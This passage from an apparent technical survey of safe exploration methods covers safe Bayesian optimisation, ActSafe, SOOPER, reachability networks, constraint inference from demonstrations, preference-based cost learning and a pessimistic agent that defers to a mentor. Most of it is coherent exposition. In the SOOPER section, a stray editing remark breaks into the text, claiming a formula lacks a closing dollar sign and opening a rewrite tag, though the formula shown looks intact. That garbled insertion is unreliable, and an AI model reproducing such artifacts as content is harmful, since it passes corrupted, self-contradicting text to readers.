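If the drone is in a corridor with a metre of clearance on either side and $a$ is 1.1, it can't certify any plan longer than 25 steps. It could reduce the 1 cm error by collecting data at the far end of the corridor, but if the far end is 40 steps away, it can't certify the trip and never gets the data. Extra state variables make this worse, because a worst-case bound has to cover the case where the errors in all of them push in the most harmful direction at once.

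The best remedy is a feedback controller that keeps correcting the drone's position. This can bring $a$ below 1, and the error then stays bounded however long the flight lasts. But the learner must show that the controller works in states it hasn't visited.

The proof for *ActSafe* (2024), a method for continuous systems that the next section describes, also gets much weaker over long tasks. It bounds the model's total uncertainty over an episode of $T$ steps, after $N$ episodes, by a quantity proportional to

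$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2\gamma}{N}}.$$

If episodes are twice as long, the learner needs 16 times as many of them to keep this quantity constant, even if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stay the same. The quantity is an upper bound on the uncertainty, so the learner may need far fewer episodes in practice.

The methods must also be more cautious about the constraint function in higher dimensions. The multiplier that keeps the confidence intervals valid grows with the information gain, so in high dimensions the intervals widen as data come in, and each measurement certifies a smaller ball of points as safe.

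### Lower bounds that apply to any learner

A lower bound shows that even the best possible algorithm needs a certain amount of data. Vakili and colleagues cite one that Scarlett and others proved in 2017. When a learner looks for the maximum of a function with a bounded RKHS norm under a Matérn kernel, its total loss over $T$ trials must, for some such function, grow at least as fast as

$$T^{\frac{\nu+d}{2\nu+d}}.$$

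The average loss per trial therefore can't shrink faster than $T^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$. With $\nu = 5/2$, halving the loss takes about 7 times as many trials in two dimensions, 21 times as many in six, 64 times as many in ten and about 1,000 times as many in twenty.

This result is about optimisation without a safety constraint. It also applies to safe learners, which must solve the same problem even if every point turns out to be safe. Some of the difficulty in high dimensions therefore does not come from the safety constraint, and no algorithm can remove it without assuming more about the function.

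Sridharan and Yoo show how much a stronger assumption can help. If the constraint is linear and the learner knows that every action within a distance $b$ of the origin is safe, their algorithm's total loss is of the order

$$\frac{d}{b}\sqrt{T}\,\log\frac{T}{d\delta}.$$

The dimension now appears mainly as a factor of $d$ and not in the exponent of $T$, because the learner has only $d$ unknown numbers to estimate, however large the space is. Ten times as many dimensions therefore increase the loss about tenfold. But this result assumes that the boundary between safe and unsafe choices is straight, which is rarely true of real dangers.

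Their impossibility result from the first section is a different kind of lower bound, which applies even in one dimension to any learner that must stay safe in every round. Sridharan and Yoo find that much of this difficulty disappears if the constraint only has to hold on average, since the learner can then try actions that might be unsafe and make up for violations later.

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) proves a lower bound on the number of measurements a learner needs to find the best safe option when rewards and safety values are linear. The paper's analysis suggests that this bound is too low, because it counts only the measurements needed to verify the right answer. A learner also has to find that answer, and the order in which it tests the options can make a large difference.

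None of these results gives the minimum number of trials a learner needs to explore safely under a GP constraint in $d$ dimensions, so it is unclear how many trials are needed for safety and how many for learning any complicated function. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) studies learners that first explore without a reward and later compute a policy for whatever reward they receive. Its tabular algorithm keeps expected cost within a budget while it explores, and needs hardly more data than an unconstrained learner. But for a robot with six state variables and 100 values for each, a tabular learner would still have to learn about $10^{12}$ separate states.

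## Scaling up, and what each method gives up

The simplest way to keep a search small is to tune fewer parameters. In a tutorial example from Stenger and colleagues, a cart-pole controller has four gains and the engineer tunes only one. She needs few trials, but she can't find settings that require changing the other three. Methods that search more dimensions drop part of the guarantee, need more knowledge before the first trial, or both.

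### One line at a time

SafeLineBO, the algorithm Kirschner and colleagues used to tune a laser, draws a line through the best setting found so far and runs SafeOpt on that line. It then moves to the best setting on the line and draws another. The number of candidates on a line, say 100, doesn't grow with the number of parameters, so the grid stays small even for a machine with forty. A line can run in a random direction, parallel to an axis, or in the direction in which performance is estimated to improve fastest. All the lines share one GP, so measurements on one line also help on the next.

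Each search is as safe as SafeOpt under the same assumptions, but the learner may no longer reach everything that SafeOpt could. Suppose the safe region is shaped like a U, the learner starts at the top of the left arm, and the best setting is at the top of the right arm. SafeOpt can follow the bend to reach it, but SafeLineBO searches along straight lines and can't cross the unsafe gap between the arms. If performance is worse at the bottom of the U, the starting point remains the best setting found so far, so every new line passes through it and the learner never gets round the bend.

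Searching along lines still takes exponentially many trials to find the global optimum. For random directions and no safety constraint, Kirschner and colleagues prove that the loss after $K$ lines shrinks at least as fast as $K^{-2/(d_e-1)}$, down to the accuracy of the line searches, where the effective dimension $d_e$ is the number of independent directions in which performance varies. Halving this bound takes twice as many lines if $d_e$ is 3, 32 times as many if it is 11, and about a million times as many if it is 41. Near an optimum where the function is bowl-shaped, the number of trials needed grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the method works best as a local search.

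The laser was SwissFEL, which accelerates electrons to produce X-ray pulses. Experts picked between 5 and 40 parameters to tune. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the search found a setting with a higher pulse energy than the experts' previous one. In a direct comparison, the safe version kept the energy above its lower limit. Kirschner and colleagues show only one run with 40 parameters. Electron losses also have to stay below a limit, but the loss monitors were unavailable. The main constraint was therefore on the pulse energy, which the algorithm was also maximising, so the test gives little evidence about hazards that can't be detected from performance.

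Fiedler and colleagues also proposed a version of their LoSBO algorithm for more dimensions, called Lipschitz-only GP-UCB. Under LoSBO's rule, each measurement certifies a ball of settings as safe. The new version searches each ball with a continuous optimiser for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, so it needs no grid. LoSBO's guarantee against violations still holds, but the new algorithm has no expanders and no guarantee that it will explore everything it safely could. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on artificial functions with up to ten dimensions. A ball covers a tiny part of a ten-dimensional space, so this algorithm also works mainly as a local search.

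### Interrupting a trial to reach a separate safe region

Neither of these algorithms can cross an unsafe gap. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) describes one that can, because it watches the system during a trial and can stop the trial early. It works as follows:

1. It explores around the seed as SafeOpt does, and stores the states that the system passes through together with the setting in use. If a setting kept the system safe from some state onwards, it is also a safe choice when the system starts in that state.
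2. When local exploration has nothing more to offer, it starts a trial with an uncertified setting.
3. During the trial, it compares the current state with the stored ones. If the system is about to get too far from every state with a known safe setting, it switches to the setting stored for a nearby state.
4. If the trial ends without a switch, the new setting becomes another seed, and local exploration continues from there.

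GoSafeOpt could therefore try the setting of 3.5 that SafeOpt couldn't reach in the one-dimensional example. It only has to establish beforehand that it can stop the trial in time, not that the whole trial will be safe.

The method requires frequent measurements of the state and a second Lipschitz constant, which limits how much safety can change between neighbouring starting states. It also can't protect against failures too sudden to interrupt. Sukhija and colleagues demonstrated it on a robot arm, but *ActSafe* points out that such methods are practical only for simple controllers with few parameters.

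### Searching a compressed space

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) addresses problems with up to several thousand parameters. Its algorithm, HDSafeBO, converts each setting into a shorter list of numbers, searches among the short lists, and converts its choice back into a full setting. The kernels depend only on the distance between two settings, so the conversion has to preserve distances. If it does, a safety estimate for the short list also holds for the full setting.

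In most of their tests, Wei and colleagues do the conversion with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the recorded settings vary most. Reducing 1,000 parameters to 50 directions can't preserve every distance. Two settings that differ only outside those 50 directions become the same point, even if one is safe and the other isn't. They therefore require more directions than the problem's effective dimension. Even then, the chosen directions may leave out one that matters for safety, because the analysis uses only the settings, not their safety values.

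HDSafeBO also has a weaker safety requirement. Each trial must be safe with a probability of at least $\alpha$. With a threshold of 0, the algorithm permits a setting if

$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge 0, \qquad \Phi(\beta) \le 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\Phi(\beta)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\beta$. For $\alpha = 95\%$, the largest possible $\beta$ is −1.64, so the rule uses a lower confidence bound, as SafeOpt does. For $\alpha = 30\%$, $\beta$ can be as high as 0.52. A setting with a predicted value of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 then passes, although its chance of being unsafe is about 66%.

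This optimistic rule makes the search efficient, but a designer can use it only by accepting a violation probability above 50%. Even if the required probability of safety is 95%, it applies to each trial separately. If every trial had an independent 5% risk, the chance of completing 100 trials without a violation would be 0.6%. By contrast, SafeOpt's guarantee with $\delta = 5\%$ covers the whole run.

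The algorithm further limits its search to a cube around the best safe setting so far. It doubles the cube's sides after a series of improvements and halves them after a series of failures, counting unsafe trials as failures.

Wei and colleagues tested HDSafeBO on artificial functions with 1,000 parameters and an effective dimension of 40. SafeOpt couldn't expand from its starting points. HDSafeBO found better settings than five other methods for high-dimensional problems, and a higher share of its trials were safe. These functions came from the GPs that the theory assumes, so the test was favourable. The researchers also optimised the activity of 55 simulated hand muscles to turn and hold a bottle, and tried the method on nerve stimulation that produces movement in people.

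### ActSafe: modelling the robot instead of the policy

A neural network policy has too many parameters for any of these searches. *ActSafe* instead models the dynamics, and the learner uses this model to predict a policy's cost. The model's inputs are the robot's state and action, however large the policy is.

ActSafe treats the problem as a CMDP and considers a policy only if its expected cost stays within budget under every dynamics function that fits the data. In the first stage, it ignores the reward and picks the permitted policy that would visit the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain. As the model improves, more policies meet this condition. After a fixed number of episodes, a second stage maximises the reward.

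The proof extends SafeOpt's reasoning from settings to policies. Two policies that choose similar actions in the same states have similar expected costs, so if one is well within budget, policies close to it are also within budget. Given a set of safe starting policies and the usual GP assumptions, every policy the learner tries is within budget with high probability, and the final one is close to the best it could safely reach. But the required number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length. For episodes of 1,000 steps, that factor alone is $10^{18}$. The image-based tests used 5,000 episodes of this length.

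The first tests of ActSafe with GPs used a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, for ten episodes each. ActSafe incurred no safety cost, while a version that trusted the model's average prediction did. ActSafe's caution also left it with less reward at the end than that version. Even in these tests, the program checked policies only approximately, using a sample of possible futures instead of every plausible model.

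For robots that navigate by camera, ActSafe replaces the GP with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task. It measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree and adds this to the predicted cost, with a weight set as a tuning parameter. The policy had 750,000 parameters. Across ten random initialisations, ActSafe exceeded the budget much less than the algorithms it was compared with. In three harder navigation tasks with sparse rewards, it went over budget once.

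These results exclude the first 200,000 steps, a warm-up period in which the agent collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. The researchers say that safety is impractical for a randomly initialised network without prior knowledge, and that the warm-up could be supervised. The budget was 25 per episode, so an agent could stay within it and still touch hazards regularly.

### SOOPER: switching to a backup policy in time

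ActSafe must find policies that are safe from start to finish. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that lets the learner try a policy that may not be safe throughout, and hands control to a backup policy before the cost budget runs out. The backup policy comes from a simulator or recorded data. It may perform poorly, but its expected cost must be within the budget.

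#### The test before each action

Before the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the backup policy forever:

$$\bar{C}_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} q^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda_p \lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

` block above is missing a closing `$` after `\lambda_p`, so this is the corrected version:

<rewritten>
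The average is computed using the model's mean prediction after $n$ episodes. The discount factor $q$ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. The term $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty, and $\lambda_p$ converts it into extra cost. If $\lambda_p$ is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the true expected cost under any plausible model. Computing this estimate is much easier than searching for the worst model.

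SOOPER also keeps a running total of the costs so far in the episode. At step $t$, the learner may take its action if

$$\sum_{k<t} q^k c_k + q^t\,\bar{C}_n(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and, for simplicity, there is no discounting. The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost from here | Penalty for uncertainty | Total | Result |
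|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode, early | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Learner acts |
| First episode, later | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Backup policy takes over |
| The later situation again, after 50 episodes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Learner acts |

The learner passed the test at its last step before the switch, so the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost was within budget. That estimate already assumed that the backup policy would take over next. If the first action fails the test, the backup policy runs for the whole episode, and its cost is within budget by assumption. Predictive control uses the same principle when it keeps an old plan that ends somewhere safe.

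#### Planning in a model where the switch ends the episode

The learner trains its policy on episodes simulated with the model. If an action would trigger the switch, the episode ends there, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the backup policy would earn from that state.

Suppose a race car takes a short route between obstacles. Halfway along, the test fails and triggers a switch to the backup policy, which would earn 20 from that point by driving cautiously. If a slightly wider route never triggers the switch and would earn 30 over the same period, the learner learns to prefer it. If no such route exists, it settles for the backup's 20. The budget affects planning only through these endings, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the learner without a Lagrange multiplier.

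SAILR, an earlier algorithm, also ended episodes when a backup policy took over, but its designers had to choose the final reward by hand. When Wendl and colleagues removed the endings to test whether they matter, the agent continued to incur high costs on a cart-pole and a simulated race car, because it could not learn from its training that the backup policy would step in.

SOOPER adds a bonus to the reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This encourages the learner to explore and collect the data that lower the penalty in the test. SOOPER pursues reward from the first episode, whereas ActSafe explores without pursuing reward in its first stage and can perform very badly then.

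#### What the proof covers

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. The theorem requires a model whose confidence intervals contain the true dynamics everywhere. It also requires known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm, Gaussian noise and a backup policy that is within budget under every model considered possible at the start. From every state, the backup policy's future cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy for the task.

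The penalty weight that the proof uses is

$$\lambda_p = C\,\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of state variables and $C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel's maximum. Take $C = 1$, $q = 0.99$, $m = 4$, $\beta = 5$ and a noise level of 0.1. The weight is then 14,850. With a budget of 25, the learner could act only where the model's uncertainty averaged less than about 0.000017 per step, some 6,000 times smaller than the noise. Reaching that accuracy by averaging would take about 35 million readings of the same action in the same state. Until then, the backup policy would be in charge all the time.

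The theorem also bounds the total reward lost over $N$ episodes by a multiple of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the information gain. Wendl and colleagues conclude that the average loss shrinks to zero, but this holds only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$, the formula from Vakili and colleagues gives growth of at least $N^{1/6}$, which is too fast, even with a single input. So the performance result needs a very smooth kernel, unlike the safety result.

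The version that Wendl and colleagues ran differs from the one in the proof:

| In the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals that contain the true dynamics | Disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks |
| A penalty weight calculated from known constants | A penalty weight chosen by the researchers |
| The exact expected cost under the mean model | A neural network's estimate from simulated episodes |
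| Known reward and cost (with an extension to learned ones) | Learned reward and cost |
| A backup policy that is safe under every plausible model | A backup policy trained cautiously in altered simulations or on recorded data |

The first difference matters most because networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, and they then disagree little exactly where the model is wrong. The ensemble's uncertainty was reliable in the paper's tests, which is useful evidence about those tasks, but the theorem doesn't apply to that uncertainty.

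#### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained backup policies in simulators with the wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics. On five tasks, with five seeds each, its average cost stayed within budget throughout training. On every task, it matched or beat the other algorithms that stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget when the researchers disturbed each action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1.

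In another test, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart using only camera images, three at a time, each 64 by 64 pixels. A network trained beforehand turned the images into a shorter description, and SOOPER learned the dynamics of that description. SOOPER stayed within budget and performed close to the best possible. When the backup policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task, SOOPER again stayed within budget and outperformed the other algorithms.

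The last test used a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The backup policy came from a simple simulator. Over five seeds, SOOPER earned roughly twice the backup policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within budget. The researchers repeated the test with a backup policy trained on 25,000 steps of real driving, and costs again stayed within budget over five seeds.

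The car could stay within budget and still hit a tyre, because the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy and a gentle touch added little. The published curves are averages over the five seeds, so one bad run might not be visible in them, and five runs are too few to show how often a new one would go wrong. For the simulated tasks, each cost estimate was an average over 128 episodes, which would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 1,000.

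Still, this is stronger evidence than simulation alone, and SOOPER seems the most convincing of these methods for a robot with a good simulator. Besides keeping the car safe, the backup policy can help an agent learn. In a separate navigation test, SOOPER succeeded by starting from the backup policy, while agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes.

### Replacing the grid with a network

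Neural networks can also replace the grid in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trains a network $V_\theta(x,t)$ to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. At randomly chosen states and times, it computes the left side of the equation, which should be zero, and adjusts the network to bring that value closer to zero. It also trains the network to match the known margin at the end of the game. The network's size depends on how complicated the safe set is, not directly on the number of state variables. Bansal and Tomlin solved a collision problem with nine state variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten.

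A grid solver's error shrinks predictably as the grid gets finer, but a network can satisfy the equation well on average and still be badly wrong in a small region, where it may rate a dangerous state as safe. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2023), Lin and Bansal therefore test the trained network. They simulate the system from many states that the network rates as safe, and raise the value a state needs to count as safe until no simulation fails. This gives a statistical guarantee that at most a small share of the states still rated safe are unsafe.

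DeepReach needs the equations of motion and a formula for the constraint, but for some dangers nobody can write either. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) considers a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The researchers train a world model that compresses camera images into a short description, called a latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. A classifier learns which latent states count as failures. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates which states still allow the robot to avoid failure. During use, the resulting latent safety filter replaces the robot's action if the predicted result is too close to a state where failure is unavoidable.

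The world model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data, and may predict a harmless outcome where the real one would be a failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They measure how much the predictions of an ensemble differ and use held-out data to set a limit on that difference. The filter treats any predicted step above the limit as a failure, so it steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

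### Where the examples of failure come from

A latent safety filter learns what a spill looks like from recordings that include spills. Spilling sweets is acceptable because somebody can pick them up and try again. If the failure were a broken robot or an injured person, the designers would need recordings of earlier accidents or a simulator that reproduces them, so the filter could prevent an accident only after a similar one had happened or been simulated.

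The uncertainty-aware filter can avoid a danger without having seen an example of it, because it avoids everything unfamiliar. It therefore can't distinguish an unknown danger from a harmless new situation, and used alone, it would stop the robot from collecting the data that could tell them apart. Exploration requires a way to enlarge the familiar region in small steps, as SafeOpt does with expanders and SOOPER does with a backup policy.

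ActSafe's examples come from its warm-up period, and SOOPER's come from a simulator or recorded data. DeepReach needs no examples because its designers specify the dangerous states. All of these methods therefore reduce accidents during learning by relying on existing knowledge or data.

The table lists the largest problem reported for each method. "Within budget" refers to average cost, so individual violations are still possible.

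| Method | Largest problem | Knowledge at the start | Guarantee that remains | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLineBO | 40 laser parameters | Safe seed, kernel and norm bound | As safe as SafeOpt, but may miss reachable settings | Energy stayed above its limit in the comparison; no check on electron losses |
| Lipschitz-only GP-UCB | 10 dimensions, artificial functions | Safe seed, Lipschitz constant and noise bound | No violations, but no proof of full exploration | Impossible if the constants are correct |
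| GoSafeOpt | Controller for a robot arm | Safe seed, kernel, norm bound and Lipschitz constants for settings and states | Safe with high probability if every trial can be interrupted in time | None reported on the robot arm |
| HDSafeBO | 1,000 parameters, effective dimension 40 | Starting data, kernel and a conversion that preserves distances | Each trial safe with a chosen probability | Higher share of safe trials than five other methods |
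| ActSafe with GPs | Cart-pole, 4 state variables | Safe starting policies, kernel and norm bound | Expected cost within budget in the idealised version | No cost in ten episodes per task |
| ActSafe with images | Policy with 750,000 parameters | 200,000 warm-up steps | None for the neural version | Over budget less than other algorithms, after the warm-up |
| SOOPER | Control from 64 × 64 images; a real race car | Backup policy, from a simulator or recorded data | Expected cost within budget in the idealised version | Average cost within budget in the main tests |
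| DeepReach | 10 state variables | Equations of motion and constraint | None without further testing | None, since training needs no trials |
| Latent safety filters | A robot arm controlled from camera images | Recordings with labelled failures | None for the learned world model | Failures occur when people collect the recordings |

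## Learning about danger from demonstrations, feedback and advice

Suppose a robot adds weights to a glass floor panel to find out how much the panel can carry. The panel doesn't bend measurably at 40 kilograms, but it shatters at 41. No reading before the break gives the robot a reason to stop. A Lipschitz constant large enough to allow for the break would keep the robot from adding any weight. In other cases the danger builds gradually, but the chosen measurement doesn't detect it, as with the tracking error of Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor.

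A learner can't discover such hazards from its own safe measurements, so it needs help from someone who already avoids them. That person can demonstrate the task, judge what the learner has done, or give advice before it acts.

### Inferring a constraint from a detour

If an expert passes up reward, a constraint probably explains it. Suppose a warehouse floor has three rows of five squares, and an expert has to get from the left end of the middle row to the right end in as few moves as possible. The straight route takes four moves, but she goes up to the top row, along it and back down, which takes six. At least one of the three squares she avoided in the middle row must be unsafe, even though nothing marks it.

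The demonstration shows that at least one of the three squares is unsafe but not which, and that leaves seven possibilities. It also gives no information about the bottom row, because a detour that way would have taken six moves too. Each of the five squares there could be safe or unsafe, so $7 \times 2^5 = 224$ different constraints fit what the expert did. If she later crosses from top to bottom through the central square, that square and the one below it must be safe, but 48 constraints still fit.

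*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) explains that methods of this kind usually look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. In the warehouse, the smallest set is one unsafe square, and two candidates remain after the second demonstration. A learner that picks the wrong one and treats everything else as safe will drive over the hazard. Avoiding every square the expert never visited would keep the learner safe but prevent it from finding new routes.

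The inference also depends on knowing what the expert wanted. If she took a longer route to talk to a colleague, the learner will infer a hazard that doesn't exist. The learner also can't infer a hazard that was never in her way, because it didn't affect her behaviour.

### Finding the boundary with imagined alternatives

CF-KKT, the method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), applies this reasoning to continuous robots with unknown dynamics. It works as follows:

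1. It fits a model of the dynamics to the expert's recorded transitions.
2. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the expert's actions at random, and simulates the result in the model.
3. It compares the reward with what the expert's own actions would earn in the same model, including an estimate of the reward that would follow.
4. If the altered version earns more, the method treats it as unsafe and trains a neural network to rate its states as unsafe on average.

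Step 4 works because, if the altered version had been safe, the expert could have got more reward by choosing it, so her own behaviour wouldn't have been optimal. This proof assumes that the expert is perfectly optimal and that the dynamics and future rewards are known exactly. The researchers don't expect either assumption to hold exactly. The proof also shows only that some step of the altered version was unsafe, not which one. In the warehouse, step 4 would therefore treat all three middle squares as possibly unsafe.

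The training also uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for solutions to constrained problems. Roughly, if the expert could gain reward by moving slightly in some direction but doesn't, a constraint must be blocking that direction.

The researchers first tested CF-KKT in four simulated mazes with invisible obstacles. A planner used the learned constraint to find a route, and they counted the share of time steps spent in unsafe states. ICSDICE, an earlier method, also had data from policies that might have broken the constraint.

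| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Planner with the true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Even the planner with the true constraint had some violations, because its controller cut corners. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. For one of them, a four-legged robot with a blocked area, unsafe steps fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000, which is still far too many if one of them could break the robot. The constraint network had learned only from safe transitions, so safe behaviour can contain a lot of information about danger.

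When the designer knows the form of the constraint, one demonstration may be enough. On two robots that had to keep their position above −3, a version of the method estimated the limit as −2.98 and −2.05. The second estimate is poor but safe, because it only forbids some safe positions. For that robot, ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which would allow it into the unsafe area.

### Staying close to what the expert did

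Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, uses a form of Q-learning and doesn't try to identify the constraint. Q-learning estimates the total future reward (the Q-value) of each action in each state. SafeQIL also trains a second network to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and discourages Q-values higher than those of a matching demonstrated action. This makes unfamiliar shortcuts less attractive, but the agent still learns to return from unfamiliar states to familiar ones.

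The researchers recorded 40 keyboard-controlled human demonstrations for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average cost.

| Task | Ordinary learner without constraints | SafeQIL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 11.4, 0 |
| Point Circle | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 24.3, 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | 14.1, 0 |
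| Car Push | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, but the people it learned from incurred no cost and earned more reward on three of the four tasks. Each task had only three training runs, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the algorithm help. Removing the limit on Q-values in Point Goal lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, though the cost varied more between runs.

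SafeQIL still learns by acting in the environment, and some of the unfamiliar states it visits are unsafe. On a real robot, the demonstrations would therefore reduce accidents during training but not eliminate them.

### Learning costs from comparisons

Some requirements are hard to demonstrate or write down, such as how close a car may come to a cyclist before the pass feels dangerous. People may still be able to say which of two recorded drives was safer. The usual way to turn such answers into costs is the Bradley-Terry model. If $\hat{C}(\tau)$ is the learned cost of a recorded drive $\tau$, the model gives the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

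$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{C}(\tau_2) - \hat{C}(\tau_1))}}.$$

If the second drive's cost is 2 higher than the first's, for example, the person prefers the first with a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities match the recorded answers. People also label each drive safe or unsafe, which fixes the zero point. Safe drives should have a learned cost of at most 0, and unsafe ones a cost above 0.

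*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows why this can mislead an agent that has to satisfy a constrained MDP's budget. Suppose nine drives out of ten are 1 below the true cost limit, and the tenth ends in a pile-up that is 20 above it. The average is 1.1 above the limit, so the policy is over budget. Suppose the learned costs, measured relative to the limit, are −1 for each of the nine safe drives and 3 for the pile-up. They rank and classify every drive correctly, but their average is −0.6, so the policy appears to be within budget. For the average to be over budget, the pile-up would need a learned cost above 9.

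Li, Ruan and Geng's method, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone" that pushes the learned cost of unsafe drives above a positive value $\delta$ instead of only above 0. They compared it with the standard Bradley-Terry model and with an agent that observes the true costs. The table shows the average true cost of the trained policies over five runs.

| Task and cost limit | True costs observed | Standard model | PbCRL |
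|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The standard model did better on simpler walking and running tasks, and stayed within the limit in one of them. Li, Ruan and Geng prove that the dead zone raises the learned costs of unsafe behaviour, but not that it raises them by the right amount. In their tests, $\delta = 1$ worked well and $\delta = 2$ made the agent too cautious. PbCRL assumes that annotators label every drive correctly, and during training it adjusts $\delta$ until the share of drives it predicts to be unsafe matches the share they label unsafe.

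#### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied this approach to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, a safety-focused version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared a language model's answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model from the harmlessness comparisons. A Lagrangian method then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible within a cost limit.

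The cost model could learn to recognise harmful answers only because a language model had generated some for people to label. Generating them was acceptable because an answer does little harm if only the annotators read it. PbCRL also relies on labels given after the behaviour, so on a real robot it would have the same limitation as the latent safety filters in the previous section.

Li, Ruan and Geng also tried PbCRL on the Safe RLHF data with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. An AI judge gave PbCRL an 82% win rate for harmlessness, compared with 77% for Safe RLHF. They describe this test as preliminary.

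### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A learner may avoid its first accident by asking for advice before acting. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy that its designers trust.

The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, and gives each a probability that it updates from experience. The true world must be on the list. The designer also chooses a level of pessimism $\beta$ (unrelated to the confidence multiplier). At each step, the agent collects worlds, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, and it plans for the worst of them.

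Suppose there are four possible worlds with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and $\beta$ is 95%. The pessimistic agent considers the first three, whose probabilities add up to 98%. A shortcut would earn 0.9 in the first two worlds but nothing in the third, where it leads into a trap. A detour would earn 0.6 in all three. An agent that maximised its average reward would take the shortcut, but the pessimistic agent takes the detour.

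An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it also needs a rule for when to ask its mentor. It samples one possible world and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs, and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

#### Why the agent respects precedent

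As the first section showed, safe data can never rule out a constraint function that makes an untried state unsafe. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, the same fact keeps the agent safe. For an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a reactor explosion, let $\mu$ be the true world and $\mu_E$ a world that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, every observation is equally probable in both worlds, so the data can't make $\mu_E$ less likely relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the worlds that the agent considers, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor.

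The theorem limits the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ by its own choice:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent causes } E \text{ first}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent gives to $\mu_E$ at the start. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. It only has to be an event that some program within the agent's class of world models could detect.

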